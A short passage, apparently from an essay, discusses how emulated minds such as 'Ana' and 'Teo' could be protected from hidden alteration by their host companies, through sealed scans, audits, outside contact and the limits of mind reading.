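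This leaves emulations that nobody edited while they were running. A company could alter Ana's model before starting it, and an auditor could catch that only by comparing her first state with a sealed copy of the scan. Teo's case is harder because his host could have raised him to be pleased with whatever it did. There is no earlier Teo to compare him with, and reading his mind would probably confirm that he is pleased. The best protection for him is to inspect how his host treats him and give him regular contact with people who don't work for it.

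A company that could alter Ana without leaving a trace would defeat all these checks, and she might then suffer without anybody knowing. Compulsory mind reading probably wouldn't protect her either, because the company could show inspectors a recording of a happier Ana.
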